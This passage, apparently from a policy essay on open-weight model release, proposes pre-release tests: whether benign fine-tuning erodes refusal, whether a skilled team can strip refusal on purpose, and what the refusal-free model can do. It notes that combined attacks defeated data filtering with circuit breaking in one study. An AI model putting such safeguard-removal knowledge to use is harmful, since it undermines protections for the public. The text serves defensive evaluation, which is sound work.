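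Closed models have weaknesses too, but their providers can still step in when they discover a problem. This matters mainly for models that could do a lot of harm. The evidence on removing refusal training therefore supports deciding case by case whether to publish a model, based on what it can do without that training, and giving the training itself almost no consideration.

As a middle course, a developer can first offer the model through its own service, watch how people use it, and publish the weights later. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in this order, but only four days separated the UK AISI and CAISI assessment from the release of the weights. A staged release does more good if outsiders have enough time to test the model and the developer is willing to change its plans.

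### What a pre-release test should include

Each of the three questions needs its own test, because a good result on one doesn't imply a good result on the others.

| Question | Test | Results to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Does ordinary fine-tuning erode refusal? | Fine-tune the model on several harmless data sets and repeat the refusal tests | Compliance rate before and after, for each type of harm |
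| Can someone remove refusal on purpose? | Have a skilled team try, with a stated budget | Refusal rate before and after, total cost, and any loss of general ability |
| Does the model have dangerous ability? | Test the version without refusal, both as it is and after further training in the field | Scores beside those of human experts, leading closed models and other open-weight models |

The ability tests should give the altered model a search tool and relevant documents, since filtering training data doesn't protect against information in the prompt. They should also combine attacks. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering with circuit breaking withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages when each was used alone, but failed when they were used together.

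The developer should decide before the tests what result would stop the release. Without such a limit, a developer under pressure to publish can always point to another model that is nearly as dangerous. The developer should also alter the comparison models in the same way as the new one, or at least say in the report that it didn't.

Outsiders should run some of the tests, as SecureBio did for gpt-oss. They need access to the weights or to an altered version, with security strict enough to keep both from leaking. The published report can give refusal rates, costs and scores without describing the methods used to get them.

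Finally, a model that barely passes shouldn't count as safe. Its weights won't change after release, but attackers will get better tools, cheaper hardware and more data. OpenAI's tests measured what a well-funded team could do with gpt-oss in the summer of 2025, but people will still be able to download the model years later. The stopping limit should therefore be well below the level of ability that the developer considers dangerous, and lower still in areas such as hacking, where attack tools are improving quickly.
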